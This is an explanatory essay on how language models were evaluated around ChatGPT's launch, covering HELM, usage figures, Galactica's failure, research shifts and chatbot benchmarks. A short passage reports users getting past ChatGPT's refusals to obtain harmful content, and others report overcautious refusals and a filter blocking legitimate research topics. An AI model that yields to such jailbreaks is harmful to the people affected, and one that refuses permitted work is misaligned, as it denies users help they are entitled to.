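- accuracy
- calibration, or whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right
- robustness, or whether its accuracy survives changes such as typing errors
- fairness, which includes whether accuracy survives a change of dialect
- bias
- toxicity
- efficiency

Earlier benchmarks had usually tested qualities like toxicity separately. Liang and colleagues wanted to measure all seven qualities on the same tasks, so that a developer could not present accuracy as a complete evaluation of a model.

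Accurate models also tended to be robust and fair, but there were serious exceptions. Microsoft and Nvidia's 530-billion-parameter Megatron-Turing NLG scored 72.6% on a test of questions about stories, but only 38.9% when the researchers altered the wording slightly. On a test for social stereotypes, the three most accurate models were the only ones whose errors on ambiguous questions matched common prejudices.

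HELM also showed how much a benchmark score can depend on presentation. OPT, a large model from Meta, scored 79.1% on HellaSwag when each possible answer was scored separately and 30.2%, close to guessing, when the answers were presented together, as in a school exam. Although HELM was broad, it stayed close to the older idea of a test. Its core tasks included question answering, summarizing and sorting texts into categories, but not open-ended conversation.

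HELM's ranking nevertheless supported the case for human feedback. An OpenAI model tuned to follow instructions came first for accuracy, robustness and fairness. Anthropic's tuned model, with 52 billion parameters, was in the top three on each measure, alongside a model ten times its size. The comparison can't isolate the effect of tuning, because OpenAI disclosed little about how it built its model and the laboratories used different training data.

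The same evidence shows that scale still mattered. Within each family of models, the larger ones were reliably more accurate, and the ten most accurate models overall all had at least 50 billion parameters. The 530-billion-parameter model also clearly outperformed Anthropic's on tasks that depended on stored facts. It answered 38.5% of real search queries correctly from memory, compared with 28.7% for Anthropic's model.

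## Why did ChatGPT succeed with benchmark scores close to its predecessors'?

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Its language model did about as well on standard tests as models the company already sold to developers, yet within two months ChatGPT had tens of millions of users. The people who built it mostly credited ease of use, though they admitted they did not fully understand its popularity. OpenAI had changed the training, the interface and the price together, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

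### A research preview

In its launch post, OpenAI (2022) called ChatGPT a "research preview" and a sibling of InstructGPT. OpenAI asked users for feedback and offered prizes of up to $500 in credits. The post included no benchmark scores. The underlying model came from the GPT-3.5 series, which succeeded GPT-3, and had finished training in early 2022.

OpenAI already had a stronger model, GPT-4, when it decided to release ChatGPT. *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race* (Roose, 2023) reports, citing employees, that GPT-4 was nearly ready in mid-November 2022, when an executive told staff to release a chatbot within two weeks. Some executives feared that rivals would release one first, and they thought feedback on an older model would help improve the new one. Some employees expected the public to find the chatbot boring. In the August 2025 podcast episode *Nick Turley*, Turley, who runs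 the ChatGPT product, told Lenny Rachitsky that the team had planned to collect data over the holidays and then wind the service down. OpenAI called it "Chat with GPT-3.5" until the night before the launch.

OpenAI trained ChatGPT with RLHF, as it had InstructGPT, but with different data. Its trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model to help them. OpenAI mixed these with the InstructGPT data, which it had converted into dialogue. To get comparisons for the reward model, it picked chatbot messages at random from trainers' conversations with the chatbot, generated several alternatives to each and had trainers rank them, so the trainers were judging each reply as the next step in a conversation.

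OpenAI's post compares how InstructGPT and ChatGPT answered the request "Tell me about when Christopher Columbus came to the US in 2015". InstructGPT wrote that Columbus was very excited to be there and enjoyed his time. ChatGPT pointed out that he had died in 1506, then offered to pretend and imagined his surprise at the skyscrapers and at no longer being seen as a hero by some people. InstructGPT followed the instruction more literally, but ChatGPT's answer would help a user who was confused about the date and still amuse one who was joking. Because OpenAI chose the example, it illustrates what the company wanted from the new training but not how often ChatGPT noticed a false premise.

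OpenAI acknowledged in its launch post that ChatGPT sometimes wrote plausible answers that were wrong or nonsensical, and gave three reasons why this was hard to fix. Reinforcement learning had no source of truth to check answers against. Training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer correctly. Human demonstrations could also mislead the model, because trainers write from their own knowledge, while a good answer has to fit the model's. A trainer who includes a fact the model never learned may be teaching it to make things up.

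ChatGPT could also reply that it did not know an answer, then give the correct one when the user rephrased the question. It usually guessed what an ambiguous question meant instead of asking. It was wordy, partly because trainers had preferred longer answers that looked more thorough. It sometimes followed harmful instructions, and OpenAI expected its separate content filter to miss some unsafe text and block some harmless text.

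### How close were the scores?

ChatGPT's own makers said that it was no great technical advance. Heaven (2023) interviewed four of them in the months after the launch for *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, in MIT Technology Review. John Schulman, a cofounder of OpenAI, told him that ChatGPT's raw abilities, "as assessed by standard benchmarks", did not differ substantially from its predecessors', but that it was "more accessible and usable".

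Schulman gave no figures, but Ye, Chen and colleagues at Fudan University soon did in *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023). They tested six OpenAI models on 21 datasets covering nine kinds of language task. In one task, the model reads a review and decides what the writer thinks of a particular feature, such as a laptop's battery. The table shows the percentage of answers that five of the models got right with no worked examples in the prompt.

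| Model | How OpenAI made it | Laptop reviews | Restaurant reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-001 | GPT-3, fine-tuned on good answers | 85.2 | 89.3 |
| code-davinci-002 | Base of the GPT-3.5 series, trained on text and code | 92.9 | 94.7 |
| text-davinci-002 | The base, fine-tuned on good answers | 86.4 | 91.4 |
| text-davinci-003 | The previous model, with RLHF | 83.8 | 89.5 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | The previous model, optimised for chat | 85.6 | 90.7 |

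The model with no training as an assistant scored highest, although Ye and colleagues tested it on only 100 examples per dataset. The last two rows matter most for explaining ChatGPT's success. The researchers treat gpt-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI sold to developers, as ChatGPT. They found it comparable to text-davinci-003 on most tasks and weaker on three, including answering questions about a passage. Text-davinci-003, which added RLHF, roughly matched text-davinci-002 on most tasks and did worse on two. The researchers concluded that RLHF made the models' responses more human-like without directly improving their performance.

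This supports Schulman, with two caveats. OpenAI had already updated ChatGPT several times by March 2023, so Ye and colleagues did not test exactly the model first released to the public. Their tests, like GLUE and MMLU, left out conversation and open-ended writing.

Ye and colleagues also found that the original GPT-3 often produced no usable answer on these tasks unless the prompt ended with a word such as "Answer", which few ordinary users would have guessed.

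### How many people used it?

Kahn (2023) reports in *The inside story of ChatGPT* that more than a million people tried ChatGPT in its first five days. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he would have expected about a tenth of the attention. Later figures vary a good deal by source.

| Date | Figure | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| First five days | More than 1 million users | OpenAI |
| December 2022 | 2 million users | A tweet by OpenAI's president, which Altman asked him to delete |
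| End of December | 57 million users | Outside estimate by the bank UBS |
| January 2023 | 100 million monthly users, 13 million visitors a day | Outside estimate by UBS |
| Early February | More than 30 million users, about 5 million visits a day | Two people with knowledge of the figures, speaking to Roose |

The best-known figure for ChatGPT's growth is 100 million users, which made it the fastest-growing consumer application in history. The bank UBS worked from data supplied by Similarweb, a web traffic analysis firm, according to Hu's Reuters report, *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (2023). *OpenAI's ChatGPT User Base Has Grown Faster Than TikTok's or Instagram's* (2023), a summary of the same research by the think tank ITIF, gives the figure for December. However, Wodecki's *ChatGPT May Be Fastest Growing App of All Time, UBS Says* (2023) puts the bank's estimate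 at 123 million rather than 100 million.

The programmer Simon Willison (February 2023) considered Roose's 30 million much more reliable, because Similarweb estimates traffic from data that some browser extensions collect. The gap between the insiders' 5 million visits and UBS's 13 million visitors is larger than it looks, because one person can make several visits a day. Part of it may come from people who opened the page but never signed in, since ChatGPT required an account and its servers were often overloaded.

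Even by the lower figure, ChatGPT grew much faster than Instagram. By Roose's account, Instagram took nearly a year to reach 10 million users, and ChatGPT had three times as many in two months. But early sign-ups reflect curiosity as well as usefulness, and Turley remembers assuming at first that the interest would die down.

### What could explain it?

Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, agreed with Schulman that ChatGPT was not fundamentally more capable than earlier models. He told Heaven that the same basic models had been available to developers for almost a year, and that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "more aligned with what humans want to do with it". He also pointed to its dialogue format, ease of access and helpfulness, but said that OpenAI did not understand its sudden spread.

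Altman gave a similar account in March 2023, in the *Transcript of Lex Fridman Podcast with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*. He attributed ChatGPT's success to usability, "both the RLHF and the interface to it", rather than to the underlying model. He added that a model that has only been pretrained can do very well in evaluations and still be hard to use.

All these explanations came after ChatGPT had succeeded, and they tend to match the speakers' jobs. The head of alignment credited alignment, while Turley, the product manager, stresses the price and the interface. Liam Fedus, a scientist who worked on the model, told Heaven that the conversational data had turned out to have "a big positive impact". Any of them may be right, but OpenAI published no experiment that would show which.

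The closest thing to a controlled comparison for ChatGPT's dialogue training is text-davinci-003, which OpenAI released two days before ChatGPT (VentureBeat, 2022). It belonged to the same series, was also trained with RLHF and scored about as well on tests. But OpenAI offered it to developers without promoting it to the public, and it did not attract comparable attention. RLHF and a good model were evidently not enough for that. We can't tell from this comparison how much the dialogue data added, because text-davinci-003 lacked both that data and ChatGPT's free public chat page.

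A chat interface lets users follow up on a poor answer and, as Schulman observed, get what they want "by going back and forth". But the format was old, and BlenderBot, a chatbot that Meta had released some months earlier, had flopped. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told Kahn that beta testers had not embraced ChatGPT as the company hoped, because they were unsure what to talk to it about. OpenAI turned for a while to building expert chatbots for particular professions. Fedus and Schulman remember the testers' reactions more favourably, so this evidence is mixed. Turley says that chat was the easiest thing to release and that he is "baffled by how much it took off".

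The interface and the training also depend on each other. Letting people ask follow-up questions achieves little if the model handles them badly, and dialogue training adds little if the software sends one prompt at a time. The two changes together might have had a large effect even if each alone would have had a small one.

In Rachitsky's interview *Inside ChatGPT*, Turley calls the decision to make ChatGPT free and give it a good interface "very consequential". He points out that a GPT-3.5 model had been on sale to developers for at least six months, so almost anyone could have built a similar product. He thinks ChatGPT would have taken off even with a slightly worse model. The interview's page lists the lack of a waiting list among OpenAI's accidental decisions.

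Open access may also explain why the public took to ChatGPT more readily than some of the testers did. Members of the public could copy one another's ideas, while a few invited testers may not have known what to ask. In the first 24 hours, according to Kahn, users had it debug code, write a recipe for healthy cookies and script an episode of *Seinfeld*. Schulman recalls his Twitter feed filling up with screenshots. This evidence is circumstantial, but free access probably explains the number of users better than the other causes do, since a paid service for developers could hardly have gained a million users in five days.

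**Refusals.** Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, told Heaven that ChatGPT had learned to refuse many requests from its training on human preferences. On launch day, VentureBeat's reporter asked it for antisemitic jokes, because Meta's Galactica had produced antisemitic text two weeks before, and was pleased to find some safeguards. But the same day, a user reported a harmful response to a request for a nonfiction-style story about the health benefits of crushed glass. Agarwal admitted that it was quite easy to write prompts that got past the refusals, and some users obtained code for stealing credit card numbers.

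None of this stopped ChatGPT's growth, but the refusals themselves probably attracted few users. OpenAI had given ChatGPT more freedom to discuss politics, sex and religion than Roose's sources said it had allowed DALL-E 2, its image generator. Refusals more plausibly helped by keeping many casual users from seeing the kind of output that could have forced OpenAI to withdraw ChatGPT.

OpenAI had little direct competition when it released ChatGPT, because the public could not freely use the good alternatives. DeepMind had decided against releasing Sparrow for safety reasons, and Google was offering LaMDA only in a limited test, as The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now* noted at the time. Kahn reports that Google feared for its reputation if people misused LaMDA. However, BlenderBot had also been early, and it did not succeed. Kahn also mentions that OpenAI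 was raising a large sum from investors when it released ChatGPT, which the company calls a coincidence. Even if the two were connected, the fundraising would explain the release date but not the public's response.

OpenAI introduced all the changes at once, so their effects can't be separated using the launch alone. To test them separately, OpenAI could, for example, have given some visitors text-davinci-003 on the same free page, or charged some of them for the same chatbot, and then compared how many came back. It had little reason to run such a test on a chatbot it expected to close after the holidays.

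### Galactica, the model with the better scores

Meta released Galactica in the same month as ChatGPT, but it failed despite strong test results. Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022) describe in *Galactica* a model with 120 billion parameters, trained on a collection that included 48 million scientific papers, textbooks and lecture notes. They presented it as a possible "new interface for science", and their abstract consists largely of scores.

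| Test | Galactica | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling equations in LaTeX, a format for scientific documents | 68.2% | 49.0% (latest GPT-3) |
| Mathematical questions from MMLU | 41.3% | 35.7% (Chinchilla) |
| MATH, a set of harder mathematical problems | 20.4% | 8.8% (Google's PaLM, 540 billion parameters) |

Galactica also set a record of 77.6% on PubMedQA, a test of biomedical questions. Despite its specialised training, it beat two large general models on BIG-bench.

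Meta put a demonstration of Galactica online and advertised that the model could summarise academic literature, solve mathematical problems and write encyclopedia articles. Users soon found that it produced scientific-sounding text that was false and in some cases highly offensive. Meta took the demonstration down on 17 November, after three days, as VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023) recounts.

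ChatGPT also made things up, so false statements alone cannot explain why it thrived and Galactica failed. Joelle Pineau, then Meta's vice-president for AI research, told VentureBeat that Galactica made things up less than other models did. She blamed the gap between what the research could do and people's expectation of a product that would help write their papers. Her point about expectations is persuasive, because an invented reference ruins a scientific article, while a mistake in a comic script may not matter, and OpenAI had not tied ChatGPT to any one job that demanded accuracy.

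Galactica was also harder to use. It had no RLHF, and its lead author, Ross Taylor, later admitted that his overstretched team of eight had released "a base model without checks" (statement reproduced in Willison, November 2023). In Lambert's *Interviewing Ross Taylor on LLM reasoning, Llama fine-tuning, Galactica, agents*, the interviewer recalls that a request for a poem about a sad goldfish failed unless the user typed it as a heading. Taylor says in the same interview that his team had also made the model's output more random to improve its prose, which made its citations less accurate.

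Galactica had some safeguards. The page carried four warnings that the model could invent things, and a filter rejected requests on certain topics. According to Computing's *Meta pulls Galactica language model three days after launch*, the blocked topics included racism and AIDS, both subjects of serious research. Taylor says the filter provoked complaints. ChatGPT usually explained its refusals in a sentence or two, while Galactica's users received a standard message that their query had not passed the content filters.

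Taylor doubts that a better model would have helped, and is not sure that RLHF would have either. He told Lambert that people still associated Meta with the 2016 US election, and that a company with less "reputational baggage" was always going to start the boom in language models. He has an obvious interest in playing down the model's role. The two launches differed in training, audience, purpose and owner, so comparing them can't show whether reputation or RLHF made the difference. Leading several scientific benchmarks did not, however, protect Meta's model from a hostile public. Taylor's team had wanted to learn from the demonstration what people would ask a language model, which was also one of OpenAI's main reasons for releasing ChatGPT.

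## How did researchers and rival companies change their goals?

Within weeks of ChatGPT's release, many researchers had dropped projects, and at least one company had reorganised its research team around building similar models. They may have done so without changing their minds about what makes a language model good, because money, access to models and public attention shifted at about the same time, and each gave them reasons to change their work.

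### Abandoned projects

In April 2025 Quanta Magazine published an oral history with 19 current and former researchers in natural language processing. Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, recalls that many of the problems his colleagues were working on disappeared in a day. R. Thomas McCoy, a linguist at Yale, says researchers are used to losing a single project when someone else finishes first, but ChatGPT did this to entire types of research, which became uninteresting or impractical for academics.

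EMNLP, one of the field's leading conferences, took place a week after ChatGPT's launch. Beltagy remembers people asking over lunch what was left to work on, and someone asking whether this would be the last such conference. Nazneen Rajani, who worked at Hugging Face, a company that hosts and shares AI models, gave a keynote there. A few days later, her manager told her that the company had dismissed some of its researchers and that the rest would have to choose between pretraining and post-training, which turns a pretrained model into something like an assistant. She told Quanta Magazine that researchers at the company had mostly worked on whatever they wanted until then.

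Some doctoral students formed support groups. Liam Dugan, then a second-year student at the University of Pennsylvania, says that students who had already started their dissertations had to change direction sharply, but nobody he knew left. At the next EMNLP, in December 2023, he saw hall after hall of work on prompting and evaluating language models.

Christopher Potts of Stanford used to work on sentiment classification, such as GLUE's task of judging whether a film review is positive or negative. He told Quanta Magazine that the field now concentrates on generating language and that the questions it once considered central have become peripheral, which he considers the hallmark of a paradigm shift.

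Anna Rogers, a computer scientist at the IT University of Copenhagen, denies that there was one. She argues that researchers have worked on the same premise since at least 2013, even as fashions, designs and public feeling have changed. The premise is that what a system learns from a large amount of text will help it with something else. Her view is compatible with Potts's, because his is about the questions researchers ask and hers is about the principle behind their methods. Emily Bender of the University of Washington accepts that there has been an enormous shift towards chatbots but considers it a dead end.

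Several interviewees were shocked earlier, by GPT-3 in 2020. Chris Callison-Burch of the University of Pennsylvania tried it on the problems his recent doctoral students had worked on, and thought he could reproduce five years of a student's work in a month. He says this prepared him for ChatGPT. Rogers had considered making another benchmark but lost interest, because testing a company's closed model seemed to her like "product testing for free". These accounts are memories, some several years old, from people a magazine selected. They are good evidence of what the speakers gave up, but not of how common the experience was.

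### Had researchers lost faith in benchmarks?

For *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*, Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues (2023) interviewed 26 fellow specialists between November 2022 and May 2023. They happened to have started before ChatGPT appeared. Each interview lasted about an hour and began with how the field had changed since the interviewee's career started. The researchers labelled recurring themes in the interviews, revised the labels at weekly meetings, and counted citations and terms in published papers to check whether the changes people described had happened.

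The interviewees described a cycle. After a breakthrough, researchers publish a wave of papers applying the new method to one task after another. When the easy gains run out, they examine the method's flaws and look for alternatives, until one of these becomes the next breakthrough. Several interviewees placed current work on prompts, or "ChatGPT for X", in the first phase and had a low opinion of it. They disagreed about scaling. Some called it a reliable recipe that required little thought, while a minority said large models were now showing unexpected abilities.

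Older interviewees remembered a time before benchmarks, when a small community whose members all knew each other judged systems by demonstrations. One of them blamed Anthony Tether, who became director of DARPA in 2001, for demanding yearly scores from projects that might have led to a breakthrough. Others strongly disagreed and said comparing results had brought people together and helped the field drop methods that were elegant but didn't work.

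Many of the 26 still considered benchmarks necessary, but nearly all found them increasingly insufficient. Gururaja and colleagues heard three main complaints:

- Reviewers accept a higher score as a result that needs no further justification, so researchers look for tricks that raise it.
- Tests wear out too quickly. Labelling words as nouns, verbs and so on occupied the field for about 20 years, while models now master a new benchmark in a few years or even months.
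- Many tasks have little use outside research. One person from industry said that most academic benchmarks "are not real tasks".

One interviewee proposed giving up a benchmark once higher scores would no longer improve the world, even if models could still achieve them, which would make usefulness the standard. But ChatGPT can't have caused most of the discontent with benchmarks, since 88% of the specialists surveyed in the spring of 2022 already thought the field focused too much on them. The interviewees did find the level of outside interest new. One remarked that nobody had ever visited a website to run a parser, a program that analyses grammar. The sample leaned heavily towards North America and included only people with at least three publications in the field, so it may miss newcomers who learned the subject through ChatGPT.

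A year after ChatGPT's launch, *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (Goldblum, Anandkumar and colleagues, 2023) asked a few prominent researchers whether the field was moving beyond academic benchmarks. Zachary Lipton answered that the field was using them differently. He said that for ten or fifteen years researchers had built hundreds of models to do well on a single benchmark, but developers now tested each new general-purpose model on hundreds of benchmarks, without making any single score their goal.

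Andrew Gordon Wilson thought the standard benchmarks were losing their scientific value, because record scores now depended more on engineering details and computation than on new ideas, but he wanted new ones. Kyunghyun Cho said researchers had preferred questions with one-word answers out of laziness, because they were easy to mark, and that nothing prevented academics from evaluating longer text properly. Both still wanted measurement, and complained mostly about what the old tests left out.

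### A precedent from 2005

Language researchers had been through something similar before ChatGPT. In 2005, Franz Och of Google showed a chart in a talk to machine translation specialists on which accuracy kept rising as his system trained on more text, up to more than a trillion words. Academics feared for their grants and students for their dissertations. Saphra, Fleisig and colleagues, one of whom attended the talk, use the episode in *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2024) to advise researchers who felt the same way about ChatGPT.

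Companies dominated machine translation into English for several years, but in 2013 an academic group with modest hardware clearly won the field's annual contest. By then, efficient free software had made large language models of the older kind cheap to train. Neural networks later displaced that approach, and Google Translate switched to them in 2016. Saphra and colleagues conclude that gaps in scale are temporary. But they acknowledge that the computation used for the largest models is now growing much faster than hardware improves, so academics who wait for cheaper machines may fall further behind.

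The history of machine translation evaluation is a closer match. Researchers relied on an automatic score called BLEU, which counts how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one. When they found that BLEU did not always agree with people's judgement, they asked people to compare translations instead. These comparisons often failed to produce a consistent order, as when judges prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Judges who gave a single overall verdict also tended to reward fluent text even when it was unfaithful to the original.

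Saphra and colleagues expected chatbots to bring back all these difficulties in a worse form, because raters must also judge qualities such as coherence and informativeness, often on topics where people disagree. They recommend measuring what people can do with a model's output, which implies that neither a benchmark score nor a user's approval is a good enough goal. Translation researchers have done this by counting the corrections a professional has to make, or by testing whether readers of a translation can answer questions about the text. Usefulness was therefore an established idea in translation research long before chatbots made it popular.

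### What the publication counts show

Interviews cannot show how many people changed course. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LMs*, Zhu and Rzeszotarski (2024) searched 7,650 papers from ten major conferences between mid-2020 and December 2023 for the phrase "language model" or its common abbreviations. Their figures for EMNLP are useful because the 2022 meeting came a week after ChatGPT's release, too soon for the release to affect its papers.

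| EMNLP | Papers | Papers that mention language models | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 750 | 337 | 45% |
| 2021 | 846 | 454 | 54% |
| 2022 | 827 | 571 | 69% |
| 2023 | 1,047 | 877 | 84% |

The share rose by about 15 percentage points in the year before ChatGPT and again in the year after. A single mention is enough for a paper to count, so the share is a poor measure of how central language models were to the work. For this reason, Zhu and Rzeszotarski also counted how often the terms occurred. The average number of mentions per paper grew in step with the share of papers until the end of 2021, then grew faster. By EMNLP 2023 it was 168% higher than expected from the share alone. This acceleration also began before ChatGPT, although it was steepest in 2023.

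Between 2020 and 2023, OpenAI's GPT family overtook Google's BERT and its derivatives as the models named most often in EMNLP papers. The BERT family's share of all mentions of specific models fell from 55% to 25%, while the GPT family's rose from 5% to 30%. This shift fits Potts's description of a field that turned from classification to generation, because BERT is mainly a tool for analysing text, while GPT models generate it.

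Part of the change came from researchers who were new to language models. *Topics, Authors, and Institutions in Large Language Model Research* (Movva, Balachandar and colleagues, 2023) analysed 16,979 papers on large language models and compared 2023 with the previous five years. Half of the first authors in 2023 came from other areas of computer science. Submissions on language models to the "Computers and Society" category of the main preprint site grew twentyfold. According to *Understanding the LLM-ification of CHI* (2025), a review of research on how people use computers, the two fastest-growing topics in the same dataset were the models' effects on society and how people interact with them.

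This kind of growth can change a field's typical goals even if no one changes their mind. A scholar who had always studied how people use software could now study how they use ChatGPT, which would add to the number of papers on usefulness.

*The Future of NLP May Not Be at NLP Conferences* (Jurgens, 2026) identified about 63,000 papers on language processing and traced where 4,181 established specialists published up to 2026. About 4% of their papers appeared at general machine learning conferences in 2015, compared with 31% in 2025. The share at language processing conferences stayed at 76–80% until 2020 and then fell to 63%. The turning point came between 2020 and 2022, which again suggests that ChatGPT reinforced a shift already under way.

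Jurgens also looked at why researchers might move. Papers at the general conferences received about 75% more citations than similar papers from the same year at the language conferences, and 118% more when he compared papers by the same author. He does not claim that the choice of conference causes the difference, but researchers who notice it have a reason to move, whatever they think of benchmarks or chatbots. By one broad classification of topics, most of the gain at the general conferences came from people sending the same kind of work there instead. By a finer classification, those who moved had also changed their topics more than those who stayed.

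### Do successful models set the standards?

Dotan and Milli (2020), in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, offered a general theory of such changes almost three years before ChatGPT. They start from the "model-type", a family of methods such as neural networks or decision trees. Researchers who commit to one type choose problems that might extend its reach, look for solutions within it, and build up the data, hardware and software it needs. As more people join them, these resources become standard, and the field begins to test every model under the conditions that suit the favoured type. Supporters of different types would disagree about which tests matter, so no comparison is neutral.

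Dotan and Milli's main example is the neural network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012. Neural networks had already won four computer vision contests in the previous sixteen months without causing a comparable stir. To explain why this victory mattered so much more, they point to the size of the test. ImageNet's 2010 contest had about 1.46 million images in 1,000 categories, while the better-established rival contest had 19,737 images in 20 categories. Researchers who took ImageNet as decisive were also accepting that progress meant doing well with huge amounts of data and computation. Dotan and Milli argue that this standard has political consequences because it favours rich companies, uses more energy and encourages the collection of personal data.

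Parts of the ChatGPT story fit this account. Similar models had been on sale to developers for months but, like the earlier contest winners, had attracted less attention. After one conspicuous success, researchers turned away from classification, where the Fudan tests had found that training for chat brought little benefit, and towards open-ended writing, at which chat models excel. The new standard is also expensive to meet. A laboratory needs paid raters or many users to learn which answers people prefer, and companies can get both more easily than universities can.

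ChatGPT spread a standard that a few companies had already adopted. Before it existed, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had defined qualities such as helpfulness and safety and trained models to have them. ChatGPT was also not a new type of model. It was a neural network of the same general kind as GPT-3, trained differently. Researchers may also have changed their goals partly because they thought older problems were solved, which would not require new values. One researcher who spoke to Gururaja and colleagues named 2020 as the year when "classification was solved".

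### Access, money and publicity

Closed models are the clearest case of researchers changing their behaviour before their beliefs. OpenAI did not publish GPT-3's code, and researchers had to pay to use the model. Sam Bowman, who now works at Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine that the community for a while frowned on studies that were mainly about this private product. By the end of 2023, papers named the GPT family more often than any other. Yet most of the people Gururaja and colleagues interviewed doubted the scientific value of experiments on models whose workings they couldn't inspect. Researchers used these models anyway because they were the most capable available.

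Others tried to restore access. Beltagy says that ChatGPT showed how far ahead OpenAI was, so his institute began planning to build models from scratch. In 2024 it released OLMo, a fully open language model. Few universities could have done the same. Vukosi Marivate of the University of Pretoria told Quanta Magazine that entering the field had become both easier and harder, because anyone can learn something by testing a model but serious work requires a lot of computing power.

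Money also complicated scientific disagreement. Tal Linzen, of New York University and Google, finds it confusing to pretend to have a scientific conversation when some participants have a stake in a company that may be worth $50 billion. In late 2023 Yejin Choi, now at Stanford, showed that the latest GPT models became very bad at multiplication when the numbers had three or four digits. People who had done no experiments themselves asked whether she had done hers correctly, which had never happened to her before.

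Bender counted five working days between January and June 2023 on which no journalist contacted her. Ellie Pavlick of Brown University and Google DeepMind told Quanta Magazine that scientists realised success could mean becoming known outside their field, and that many now give papers titles meant for journalists and technology enthusiasts. This new standard of success has little to do with whether a model is helpful or safe.

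### Google's alarm

Google considered conversation important before ChatGPT was released. In 2020 its researchers scored Meena on how sensible and specific its replies were, and by January 2022 they were also scoring LaMDA on safety and groundedness. But Google had kept LaMDA in a limited test. In December 2022 the *New York Times* reported that Google's management had declared a "code red" over the threat to its search business and that its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had reassigned teams to work on AI products.

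On 6 February 2023 Google announced Bard, a chatbot built on a smaller version of LaMDA. In an advertisement, a user asked Bard which discoveries by the James Webb Space Telescope would interest a nine-year-old. One of Bard's answers was that the telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. Astronomers had taken the first such pictures with another telescope in 2004. Reuters pointed out the mistake on 8 February, and shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, closed almost 8% lower that day, a loss of about $100 billion in market value.

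LaMDA's groundedness score was meant to detect this kind of mistake, but having the measure did not ensure that anyone checked the advertisement. The fall in the share price is poor evidence that investors had begun to value accuracy. Microsoft had presented a new version of Bing, with a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology, the day before, and Google's own presentation on 8 February disappointed many viewers. Investors may have feared that Google would lose its dominance in search.

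In April 2023 Google merged its two main AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, into Google DeepMind under Demis Hassabis. Pichai said that combining their staff and computing resources would speed up progress. Movva and colleagues found that industry's share of papers on language models fell in 2023, largely because Google and other big technology companies published less. These changes suggest that Google became more willing to release products and concentrate its resources, but its published ideas about what makes a good chatbot had changed much less.

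### Meta's two reports

Meta released two families of language models within five months, and its papers on them emphasise very different results. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, February 2023) introduced the first family. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, July 2023) introduced the second, including Llama 2-Chat, a version trained as an assistant.

| | LLaMA | Llama 2-Chat |
|---|---|---|
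| Largest model | 65 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
| Intended users | Researchers | Researchers and most businesses |
| Prominent result | The 13-billion-parameter model beats GPT-3 on most benchmarks | Raters find the largest model about as helpful as ChatGPT |
| Human comparisons that Meta collected for training | None | More than 1 million |
| Main tests for harm | Automatic tests of toxicity and bias | Raters' verdicts on answers to about 2,000 hostile prompts |

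The first LLaMA paper includes a short experiment in training the model to follow instructions, which it says was not its focus. The paper still used a multiple-choice benchmark, MMLU, to measure the result, and the score rose from 63.4% to 68.9%.

For Llama 2-Chat, Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, because a single model struggled to predict both. Raters then compared the chatbot with its rivals on about 4,000 prompts. The largest version beat ChatGPT in 36% of comparisons, tied in 31.5% and lost in 32.5%. Touvron, Martin and colleagues warn that the prompts included no programming or reasoning problems, and that in longer conversations the raters judged only the final answer.

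The contrast partly reflects what Meta was releasing. LLaMA was a base model for researchers to build on, so nobody would expect it to converse well, whereas Llama 2-Chat was an assistant that most companies could use commercially for free. The second paper also gives a table of benchmark scores for the base version of Llama 2, much like the one in the first paper. Meta had released a chatbot before ChatGPT, so its interest in conversation was not new. But between February and July, people's ratings of an assistant became a main selling point for its most important language model.

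## How is the quality of a conversation turned into a score?

Shortly before Meta paid people to compare Llama 2-Chat with ChatGPT, researchers at several universities showed how little a benchmark like MMLU reveals about a chatbot. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) tested Meta's original LLaMA and Vicuna, a version they had fine-tuned on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online. They used MMLU and their own test of conversation, MT-Bench, which is scored from 1 to 10.

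| Model | Fine-tuning text | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | None | 35.2 | 2.74 |
| LLaMA-13B | None | 47.0 | 2.61 |
| Vicuna-7B | 4.8 million tokens (about 3,000 conversations) | 37.3 | 5.95 |
| Vicuna-7B | 370 million tokens | 47.1 | 6.00 |
| Vicuna-13B | 370 million tokens | 52.1 | 6.39 |
| GPT-4 | Not disclosed | 86.4 | 8.99 |

Training a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 3,000 conversations more than doubled its MT-Bench score but barely changed its MMLU score. The resulting model, a version of Vicuna, scored nearly 10 points below LLaMA-13B on MMLU but more than twice as high on MT-Bench. Training on 77 times as much conversation raised the MMLU score by another 10 points but hardly changed the MT-Bench score.

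One of the paper's examples starts with an MMLU question about what happens when the US Federal Reserve buys bonds. MMLU scores only the answer to that question, and LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B both answered correctly that the money supply increases. When they were then asked for three ways this affects daily life, LLaMA listed "increasing the money supply" three times with small variations, while Vicuna explained the effects on interest rates, inflation and jobs.

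A base model like LLaMA is expected to score low on MT-Bench, but MMLU could not distinguish it from a usable assistant. MT-Bench has the opposite weakness, because a small amount of training can give a model an appealing manner without teaching it much else. Zheng and colleagues therefore recommended using both kinds of test. GPT-4 came first on both, so a model can be both knowledgeable and good at conversation.

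### Set questions and open votes

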